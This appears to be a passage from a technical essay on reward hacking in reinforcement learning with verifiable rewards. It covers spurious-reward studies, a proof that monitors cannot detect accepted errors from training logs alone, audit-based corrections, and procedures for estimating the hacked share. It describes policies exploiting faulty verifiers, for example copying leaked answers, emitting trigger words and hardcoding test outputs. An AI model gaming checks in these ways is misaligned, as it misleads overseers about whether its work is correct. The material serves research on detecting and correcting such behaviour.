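where y′ is some response to another problem x′, and K measures how closely the two responses' gradients align. If K were zero between different problems, training on one would leave the others alone. In their runs, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions that the starting model had written for other problems. Clipping did not contain the spillover. The share of probability changes outside the clipping range stayed steady on the training batch but kept growing on a separate set of responses.

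A trait can therefore grow on a prompt where its covariance with the reward is zero. For example, answers grew longer on problems that the model already solved every time. When the covariance is averaged over many prompts, its sign is more reliable than its size. The covariance also needs recalculating as the policy changes.

### Selection without merit

A positive covariance means that training is selecting for the trait or for something that comes with it. It doesn't show that the trait is legitimate, because the advantages are based on the verifier's scores, including any that are wrong. If the three successful rollouts with code had copied a leaked answer key, the covariance would still be 0.25.

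Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which faults were planted in the checker for arithmetic tasks. The damage to accuracy tracked how often the policy initially produced a fault's trigger, multiplied by the advantage of responses containing that trigger. When advantages average zero, this product is essentially the covariance between the trigger's presence and the advantage. When the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it wrongly accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stayed at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because doing so brought too little advantage.

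The test also can't distinguish a useful trait from others that tend to occur with it. In the eight-rollout example, the four correct rollouts might be exactly those in which the model checks its answer by substitution. Code would still have a covariance of 0.25, even though it makes no difference to correctness among either the checked or the unchecked rollouts. Splitting the rollouts by whether the model checks its answer reveals this, but only if someone has thought of checking as the likely cause. Intervening on the trait gives stronger evidence. For example, researchers can force the model to use code, or forbid it, and see whether the acceptance rate changes.

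### A run with random rewards

To test whether the algorithm would have favoured a trait anyway, a designer can repeat the run with rewards assigned by coin toss instead of by the verifier. No trait can then affect reward or correlate with something that does, so every trait's expected covariance with reward is zero. If the trait spreads just as much as before, the verifier's verdicts were not needed to spread it.

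Assigning rewards by coin toss also produces a mixture of passes and failures on almost every prompt, including those the model always solves, where the real verifier would give no training signal. Shuffling the real rewards among the rollouts in each group avoids this, because it keeps the number of passes on each prompt and breaks only the connection between the rewards and what the rollouts contain.

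A single run with random rewards can mislead, because chance effects can accumulate over hundreds of updates. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards, and repeated the experiment 16 times. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% on synthetic arithmetic in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average, so a single seed could have shown a large effect or none. The earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points from the same rollouts and rewards, so the control has to start from the same model as the run under investigation, and published results for another model can't replace it.

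Full training runs take a lot of compute. In the best-known study of random rewards, one run with a seven-billion-parameter model took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. It would take less compute to start from a checkpoint saved just before the trait began to spread and run several seeds with real and shuffled rewards for a few dozen steps.

### Python code in Qwen2.5-Math

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO and several substitutes for the correct reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

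| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss succeeds | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty boxed expression | 13.8 |

Other models mostly did not respond like this. OLMo2-7B, for instance, improved substantially only with correct rewards.

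Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution and then predicts its output, although it cannot run the program. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. With most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

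Shao and colleagues then made the untrained model open with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math only for the word "python" also improved its accuracy, although a similar reward ruined accuracy in the planted-fault experiment. When they withheld the format reward from any answer containing the word, the gain disappeared. The incorrect-label reward still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that many of the wrong labels are close to the truth, in which case rewarding answers that match them also reinforces largely sound reasoning.

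The training gains are less impressive given that adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score by 15 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed the starting scores in several such papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with simple prompting.

### The dispute over clipping and contamination

Shao and colleagues point out that the random-reward result can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct. Advantages sum to zero within a group, and if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

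Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the clipping rule, which limits growth in a token's probability to 20%. This restrains rare tokens, but it can't restrain a token with a probability of 0.85, which would have to reach an impossible 1.02 to hit the limit. Over many updates, the rule therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. With clipping off, random rewards no longer gave dependable gains, although some runs still did well. Shao and colleagues offered this account as a conjecture in the original version of June 2025, but they present it as the explanation in the abstract they revised in February 2026.

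Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least about 17 times as large as the clipping correction. The runs are better evidence than this calculation, because under random rewards the unclipped part changes direction from update to update and tends to cancel out, while even a small bias adds up if its direction is constant.

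They argue that random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is strong, because a strong model produces fewer of them. But by their formula, random rewards provide no expected signal in favour of correct answers, however strong the model is. Their explanation may account for why strong models train more steadily, but not for why they improve. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards depends on the algorithm. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, while GRPO and its predecessor PPO could raise or lower it considerably.

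*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination. It argues that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the benchmark problems before and that random-reward training helped it recall the answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, it found that only accurate rewards brought steady improvement beyond the base model. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data, the substitute rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the recall in particular layers of the network, but it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

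Contamination cannot explain all the gains, because Mao and colleagues also saw gains on synthetic problems. They then trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best score from 32 runs on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score went above 23%. The random questions contained nothing to remember or solve, so training most likely made an existing way of answering more reliable. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that such odd results depend on how well the starting model already does the task when given several attempts.

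The control is useful even if this dispute is never settled, because it uses the same algorithm, model and data as the run it is compared with. The published conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as a routine diagnostic. The dispute matters more for interpreting the accuracy gain, because if contamination is possible, a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the trait helps on new problems.

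### Back from code to prose

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math used code on 325 of the 500 MATH problems. After 150 steps, Shao and colleagues counted 410 with random rewards and 237 with correct ones. With correct rewards, code use first rose sharply, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose. The counts imply that by step 150 this model's prose answers were right 82% of the time and its code answers 74%. These figures are pooled, but they suggest that a covariance measured only at the start would have predicted the wrong outcome.

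Nguyen and colleagues saw the same move to prose in their own runs with correct rewards. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, code use declined steadily until prose dominated. From the start, prose was more accurate than code on the training problems but less accurate on Minerva. They argue that training selected prose where it worked better, and that the shared parameters carried it over to problems where it worked worse. Their reward may have contributed, since it penalised a response without a boxed answer more heavily than one with a wrong boxed answer. If prose solutions included a boxed answer more often, part of their advantage came from format.

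The effect on accuracy depends on how many attempts the model gets. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentage of problems solved changed as follows:

| Benchmark | One attempt | At least one success in many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9 → 28.0 | 81.8 → 84.8 (102 attempts) |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0 → 14.1 | 67.6 → 58.6 (102 attempts) |
| MATH-500 | 59.7 → 80.4 | 96.0 → 92.8 (250 attempts) |
| Minerva | 11.6 → 29.4 | 66.9 → 60.7 (256 attempts) |

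Accuracy on a single attempt rose everywhere, including on Minerva, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it used to solve occasionally. These figures measure the effect of the whole training run, so isolating the effect of the move to prose would take a run that held the share of code constant.

On this evidence, a designer who needs one good answer per question can provisionally call the move to prose a legitimate strategy. A designer who samples hundreds of answers and keeps any that pass a reliable check gets worse results on three of the four benchmarks. If the move to prose caused that decline, it is harmful drift for the second designer, even though the reward selected it for producing correct answers.

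## What the training record cannot show

The covariance test shows whether the change earns reward, the first question in the decision table, using only the rollouts and verdicts that a training run already stores. The next two questions concern correctness. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor can guarantee a right answer to these from the training record, even if it also reads the gradients and weights, and however much the run logs.

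### Acceptance and the hacked share

Their analysis divides responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Let p_G be the probability that the policy produces a correct response and p_H the probability that it produces an accepted error, both averaged over the training prompts. Acceptance p and the hacked share q are then

$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p}$$

and correctness is p_G = p(1 − q). The reward curve plots p alone.

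Suppose acceptance rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while the share of accepted answers that are hacked rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Correctness then falls from 0.45 to 0.42 even though the reward has gained 20 points, and the probability of an accepted error rises from 0.05 to 0.28. With acceptance at 0.70, correctness stays at or above 0.45 only if the hacked share is below about 36%.

To find out when this happens, Moya and colleagues treat training as gradient flow, an idealisation with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. With a dot for the rate of change, correctness changes at the rate

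$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

The first term is the gain from more responses being accepted, and the second is the loss from the shift towards errors. Correctness falls whenever p q̇ is larger than (1 − q) ṗ. The reward never falls under gradient flow, so it must be rising whenever correctness is falling. The policies just before and just after such a moment meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair.

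The condition can hold late in a run even if it does not hold early. If p and q both rise steadily in the example, correctness rises slightly, to about 0.454 a quarter of the way through the run, and then declines. Someone who measured correctness only once, early in the run, would have found an improvement.

### Why the hacked share grows

The verifier pays the same reward for a correct response as for an accepted error, so it isn't obvious why training should favour the errors. For each group S, let s_S be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this logarithm fastest. The odds of an accepted error against a correct response then change as follows, where N stands for the rejected responses:

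$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

Hack bias, which is never negative, arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. As that share grows, more of each update goes into producing similar errors.

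Correctness-to-hack leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if the direction that separates correct responses from rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. For example, if most rejected solutions contain calculation slips, training moves the policy away from slips, and copying an answer from the prompt avoids slips better than careful algebra does. If most rejected responses were instead failed attempts at copying, training would move the policy away from copying, and leakage would be negative.

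Moya and colleagues tested the formula on a toy problem with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, small enough that they could compute every gradient exactly. Acceptance always started at two thirds.

| Hacked share at start | Leakage at start | Hack bias at start | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | Fell throughout |
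| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | Rose |

The three runs that began with a hacked share of 30% differed only in their rejected responses, yet one kept improving and two got worse. Nobody could have predicted the outcome from the starting hacked share alone.

Training doesn't necessarily increase the share of accepted responses that are hacked. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that if training reached the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, responses with equal rewards would keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so the hacked share on each prompt would not change. Real training takes finite steps on parameters that all prompts share, often with no KL term, so the share is not guaranteed to stay constant.

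Training on a leaky reward can produce a model about as good as training on a stricter one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the study of leaky unit tests mentioned earlier, trained a small coding model on 250 basic Python tasks without a KL penalty. One set of runs earned reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward, but after 400 steps the two sets of models were only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. Among programs that passed the original tests, 14.5% failed the generated ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

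The runs did contain pressure towards errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the generated tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. Zhang found that the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and concludes that training selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. Zhang limits these findings to short runs on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Establishing them took a second test suite, because the weakly tested models would have looked better on reward alone.

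### Two versions of the truth, one record

Two engineers might watch the same run on the circle problem, one wanting only the right integer and the other wanting a correct solution of the original problem. The first would count the rollout that simplified √72 wrongly and still answered 19 as correct, while the second would count it as an error that was rewarded. Neither preference enters the reward, so both engineers have the same logs.

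Moya and colleagues' proof about detection generalises this. They compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are errors, keeping the verifier's verdicts the same in both. If a run in each world starts from the same model with the same random choices, both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same response, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. By induction, the two records agree at every step, including prompts, rollouts, verdicts, probabilities, parameters, gradients and anything a monitor could compute from them. A monitor that raises the alarm in 80% of runs with accepted errors must therefore also raise it in 80% of runs without them.

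Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help a monitor find them. If an assignment of correctness labels some accepted responses correct and others wrong, reversing all of those labels gives a second assignment that also contains errors and fits the same record. The two assignments disagree about every accepted response, so any label a monitor gives one of these responses is right under one assignment and wrong under the other. Its error rates on accepted responses under the two assignments therefore add up to 100%, even if it guesses at random, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

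A weaker goal than identification is an adjustment that makes accepted errors rarer without making correct responses rarer, which Moya and colleagues call selective control. They define it by the probability of an accepted error because the hacked share of accepted responses can fall while accepted errors become more common. For example, if acceptance rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the hacked share falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the probability of an accepted error rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

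Reversing the labels also shows that a controller that uses only the record cannot guarantee selective control. It makes the same adjustments under both assignments, so the policy follows the same path, and any step that reduces errors under one assignment reduces correct responses under the other. Moya and colleagues illustrated this in the toy problem by testing several strengths of a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. Without the penalty, every update achieved selective control under one assignment. At the strongest setting, fewer than a quarter of the updates achieved it under the opposite assignment. No update at any strength achieved it under both.

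A KL penalty has the same limitation. Moya and colleagues show that, for a policy that starts at the reference model with acceptance rate p₀, the penalty keeps the divergence below (1 − p₀)/β, and that the probability of an accepted error can then change by at most the square root of half the divergence. This limit rules out nothing unless it is below 1. If the verifier accepts half the starting model's responses, that requires β above 0.25, far more than DeepSeekMath or DeepSeek-R1 used. A stronger penalty would limit how far the probability could move, but the probability could still rise or fall.

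*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows that without some assumption about how corruption works, no strategy does well in the worst case. In one example, a robot collects high reward by standing in the shower. It may suspect that this reward is corrupt, but if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reward could be the corrupt one.

The proofs are short and rest mostly on the premise, since labels that never influence a run can't leave a trace in it. But the result has a practical consequence for a team that is unsure whether its reward measures what it intended: logging more of the same run won't help without knowledge from outside the run.

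### Where the assumptions give way

The proofs assume that each response has one correctness label, fixed before training. A written statement of intent makes this assumption more realistic, but the labels are still hard to assign. Zhang classified all 2,821 accepted programs that had failed the generated tests, because some of those tests were faulty. As the rules for excusing a program were refined, the share classified as genuinely wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. The proofs also assume that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed. If a team adds tests or harder problems partway through training, the acceptance rate and the hacked share can both change suddenly even though the policy has not changed.

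Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which is often false. *TinyV* (2025) found that a verifier for mathematics frequently failed to recognise correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses it rejected were correct, and it rejected them mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

Dropping this assumption doesn't help the monitor, because it only adds more assignments that fit the record. It also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. Suppose 60 of every 100 responses are correct throughout a run, and the verifier accepts 45 of them at first and 58 later, because the policy has learned the expected format. The reward rises by 13 points, even though the responses are no more often correct and the verifier has accepted no wrong ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw a policy adapt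 in this way in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their verifier rejected correct answers that used a common notation for equations. The policy first stopped using the notation, then learned the task almost as well as it did with a faultless verifier.

The least realistic assumption in the proofs is that nobody has any idea which accepted responses are wrong. The proofs allow every labelling that fits the verdicts, even one that any reader would reject because it treats a lone colon as a correct solution and a page of valid algebra as an error. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out the labellings their proofs rely on, and that a monitor may succeed on a particular task.

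Knowing how the verifier fails can also help. Suppose it errs at random, accepting 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones. The acceptance rate is then 0.2 + 0.7 × the fraction of correct responses, so we can calculate correctness from the reward curve. A reward of 0.55, for example, means that half the responses are correct. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, when errors are random, training reduces wrong answers as long as the verifier accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones.

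That conversion fails once the policy can influence the errors. Egashira and colleagues, who also ran the experiments with planted faults triggered by "python" and "Certainly", tested a verifier that accepted any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50, it accepted almost every wrong answer, because the policy had learned to give answers within the tolerated range. Halving that range, so that it covered only answers on one side of the true value, reduced the initial error rate but made the final policy worse. Choosing the verifier with the lower error rate before training would therefore have led to the worse policy.

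### What working detectors bring with them

Several published detectors find reward hacking in practice, and some use the same kind of data that the proofs cover. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) computed a gradient for each rollout, compressed it into a short vector and sorted the vectors into two clusters. In one test, the training prompts for maths problems contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The model often used this answer while writing a plausible solution.

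Up to this point, the method uses only the training record, and nothing in the two clusters shows which one contains the hacks. Swapping the clusters' labels would fit the data equally well, as in Moya and colleagues' reversed labels. Wang and colleagues get the missing information from outside the record. They have an expert, simulated by strong language models, read and label the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, so that the clusters can be used to detect hacks.

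On logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues' detector had an F1 score of around 80%. This score combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of hacks it catches. A language model that read the chain of thought scored about 40%, and TRACE, the detector from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, scored about 60%. TRACE needs no labelled examples but relies on the assumption that a shortcut takes less reasoning than an honest solution. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an early checkpoint on the responses that their detector judged honest. This raised true accuracy on the maths problems from 30.5% to 37.1%, while continued training with the leaked answers lowered it to 5.7%. Training without any leak reached 48.4%.

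Other detectors get their outside information earlier. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on the internal activity of two fine-tuned versions of a model, one known to be benign and one trained entirely on examples of reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) states that reward alone is not enough, since genuine and exploitative responses can both score highly. Its detector is trained on preferred responses that the researchers validated against measures of true performance.

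*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that reads sample outputs from successive checkpoints and narrows down when a shortcut appeared. The agent judges these outputs by its own sense of a decent answer, which the training record does not contain. It succeeded on exploits that used stock words and templates, which are easy to recognise as suspicious. According to the paper, auditors may need stronger external evaluation for subtler exploits. Every detector discussed here has the same weakness, because it works only to the extent that its built-in knowledge fits the exploit.

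### Correcting the run with audits

If outside information is necessary, the next thing to ask is how much of it a run needs. Moya and colleagues define an audit as a check that reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. Their method, projected audit correction, adds a term to the ordinary update:

$$\dot\theta = g_R - \lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A}$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g_R is the reward gradient, and ∇p_{H_A} is the direction that most increases the errors found by audits. P_⊥ removes the part of that direction along the reward gradient, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The method therefore pushes the policy away from known errors without changing how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Acceptance is the sum of correct responses and accepted errors, so any decrease the correction makes in accepted errors is matched by an equal increase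 in correct responses.

The correction achieves selective control if it outweighs the reward gradient's push towards errors. The full guarantee also requires the audits to cover every error the policy produces. Partial auditing can work if the audited errors are similar enough to the unaudited ones that suppressing the audited errors suppresses the rest too. If the auditor picks accepted responses at random, say one in four, each error found counts four times, so the correction has the right direction on average but is noisier.

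For a test with a real language model, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to rewrite six digits as twelve. Under the rule that 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, 112212 becomes 121221211221. The verifier compared only the last two digits with the correct answer. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and wrong digits before it, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses in each. The results below, in percent, are averages over five runs on new problems:

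| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With projected correction | All | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With projected correction | Half | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| With projected correction | A quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| With unprojected correction | All | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
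| With unprojected correction | A quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them, and lowered correctness by only two points. The projection made training faster but matters less than the theory might suggest. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of problems was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but by the end of training the version without it was at least as good.

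The task is also an easy test, because a formula supplies every audit label without error and the only exploit is one the researchers had taught the model beforehand. With full auditing, the designer has a perfect verifier and could train directly on its labels. Moya and colleagues' comparison has no run that only withholds the reward from audited errors, so it's unclear how much the gradient correction adds beyond the labels. The labels clearly matter, since correctness ended at 2.2% without them and above 93% in every run type that had them.

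The number of labels a run needs probably depends on the exploit. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten repaired most of the damage in runs that would have stalled, but runs that would have collapsed needed it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so a designer who watched only for the trigger would have judged the repaired run a failure.

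### From a suspicious curve to a verdict

In the digit task, GRPO alone finished with 99.4% of responses accepted and 2.2% correct. With a quarter of accepted responses audited, it finished with 99.5% accepted and 95.2% correct. The final rewards are too similar to tell these two policies apart. Curves of response length and KL divergence aren't reliable evidence either, because they can look alike in runs with and without hacking.

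The curves are still worth watching, because doing so takes almost no effort and they can indicate where to look. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, describes screening for known kinds of tampering and for signals such as unusually high reward for little work, but auditing complete trajectories (the full sequence of the model's actions) before calling anything reward hacking. In the latest audit, which covered 4,352 trajectories, the developers confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at the same task, which pointed to a defect in that task.

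A sudden jump in reward, a collapse in response length or a steep climb in KL divergence is a good reason to check whether accepted responses from before and after the change are correct. Only that check can determine whether the change is an exploit.

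## Testing correctness with checks the model was not trained on

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot show whether accepted responses are correct, so the evidence must come from a check that played no part in the reward. The procedure compares two points in the run:

1. Choose one checkpoint from before the change and one from after it, and have both answer the same problems with the same sampling settings.
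2. Keep the responses that the training verifier accepts, and draw about 200 at random from each checkpoint, spread over as many problems as possible.
3. Mix the two sets and hide which checkpoint each response came from.
4. Apply the independent check. Read every response that fails, and a sample of those that pass.
5. Compare the failure rates of the two checkpoints. At the later one, also compare accepted responses that show the change with accepted responses that don't.

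The early checkpoint is needed because a verifier accepts some wrong answers even before training. In Zhang's runs with leaky unit tests, suspect programs were about as common at the start as at the end. If they had been measured only at the end, they would have looked like something the policy had learned.

The check must test what the verifier was meant to test, but with a different implementation. For the circle problem, a second script that compares the final integer with 19 would repeat the first one's mistakes. A better check evaluates the expression the model wrote before adding up its parts. The correct expression, 11 − 6√2, is about 2.51, which matches the leftmost point of the circle. The wrong simplification, 11 − 2√6, is about 6.10 and fails the check. It is harder to get independent checks from language models because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite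 a study in which nine leading judge models together were worth only about two independent votes.

### From failures to a hacked share

Suppose 12 of the 200 accepted responses from the early checkpoint fail. The failure rate is 6%, but another sample of 200 would give a slightly different figure. Wilson's formula, which works well for small counts, gives the 95% interval:

$$\frac{\hat f + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

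With f̂ = 0.06, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%.

This is the failure rate, not the hacked share, because the check makes mistakes too. If it catches a fraction s of accepted errors and wrongly fails a fraction a of correct responses, then the failure rate f and the hacked share q are related by

$$f = s\,q + a\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

If a check catches 90% of accepted errors and wrongly fails 4% of correct responses, then q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, is 0.02/0.86, or about 2.3%. About eight of the 12 failures are then false alarms. Applying the same formula to the ends of the interval gives a range for q from zero to about 7%, so this sample doesn't establish that the verifier accepted any errors.

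Now suppose 30 of the 200 accepted responses from the later checkpoint fail, and acceptance has risen from 50% to 70%:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Responses accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Accepted responses that fail the check | 6% | 15% |
| Estimated hacked share | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all responses | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Correct responses, as a share of all responses | 48.8% | 61.0% |

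The failure rate rose by nine points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 15 points. This difference is more reliable than either rate alone, because a false-alarm rate that is the same at both checkpoints cancels out. The policy became more accurate but also produced more accepted errors. If most of the later failures contain a copied answer key, the copying is still exploitation, even though accuracy rose.

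These intervals assume independent responses, but several responses to one problem often fail for the same reason. Of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed Zhang's second test suite, 47.6% were actually wrong. Treating the programs as independent would give an interval of about 46% to 49%. Resampling whole problems instead of single programs gave 36.4% to 60.5%, which is about as precise as an estimate from 66 independent programs. One response to each of 200 problems therefore gives a more precise estimate than eight responses to each of 25.

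The share judged wrong also depends on weighting, and it rose from 47.6% to 80.8% when Zhang counted every problem equally instead of every program. A random sample of all accepted responses estimates the hacked share with the same weighting as the training reward. An engineer who samples one response per problem needs to weight each response by the number of accepted responses for that problem to estimate the same share.

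The later policy will also pass some problems that the earlier one never passed. Its solutions to these may fail the held-out checks because the problems are harder, so it helps to report them separately. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because a policy that cannot solve a problem honestly can earn reward on it only by hacking.

### Correct answers that fail

Many checks have a false-alarm rate well above 4%. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, and on general science questions they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. The settings alone can make a large difference. An audit tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration accepted 95.2% of these answers and another only 53.8%.

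Test suites for programs have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which language models wrote new tests to repair leaky suites, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. In Zhang's study, the rest of the 2,821 programs failed mostly because an extra test was wrong, used an input the task did not allow, expected a different convention or timed out. Counting every failure on the second suite as a hack would give a hacked share of about 15%, about twice what the detailed examination supports.

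People find these cases difficult too. Zhang began with a blind hand audit of 24 programs but discarded it because eight of the verdicts depended on properties of the tests. The replacement audit produced 20 verdicts that a program was wrong, and closer examination overturned six of them. Zhang examined every case under written rules only after these two audits.

A program can also be wrong without being a hack. *Countdown-Code* contrasts two programs that passed the visible tests but would fail on other inputs. One was meant to sum squares but returned stored answers for the two lists in the tests and zero for everything else. The other correctly sorted a list and limited each step between neighbours, but missed the requirement to set the first element to 1. The paper counts only the first program as reward hacking. But the tests accepted both, and a bug that the tests never penalise can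 also spread during training. An auditor should therefore record the two kinds of error separately and check which has become more common.

### Testing the check on known solutions

An engineer can estimate a check's error rates by running it on solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for the verifier of a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone apps. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with an annotated sequence of correct actions. It requires exact matches for fields such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge free text.

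The researchers altered correct sequences in ways they knew would keep them valid or break them, then compared the verifier's verdicts with the expected ones. For instance, swapping two independent actions should not change the verdict, but replying to the wrong email should. For the circle problem, rewriting 11 − 6√2 as 11 − √72 should pass, and changing it to 11 − 2√6 should fail.

Such tests are quick, but they cover only the mistakes someone has thought of, and an altered solution may look nothing like a real agent's work. Froger and colleagues therefore also labelled 450 agent runs by hand. The verifier accepted 95% of the correct runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. When a single language model judged each run against all the criteria at once, only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

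A verifier with high precision on runs by existing agents may not keep it during training. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the policy learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex template code, which the judge model accepted even though the message contained no answer. Adding a check on the message's style stopped this. An audit check is much less exposed to this problem as long as it isn't part of the reward.

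The estimated error rates are uncertain too. If the check wrongly fails eight of 200 known correct solutions, the estimated false-alarm rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.0% to 7.7%. The 12 failures in the earlier example would imply a hacked share of about 4.5% if the true false-alarm rate were 2%, and none if it were 6% or more. Reading the 12 responses is often a better use of time than refining the correction.

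### Choosing a check

The main options differ in what they miss:

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Run the program on inputs withheld from training | Errors that neither the visible nor the hidden inputs trigger |
| Stronger verifier or panel | Use a costlier program or several judge models | Errors that the judges share with the training verifier or with each other |
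| Human audit | Have people read responses without knowing their origin | Subtle errors in long or unfamiliar solutions |
| Transformed problem | Change features that should or should not affect the answer | Exploits that still work after the change |
| Closing the gap | Remove a suspected loophole and compare results | Loopholes that nobody suspects |

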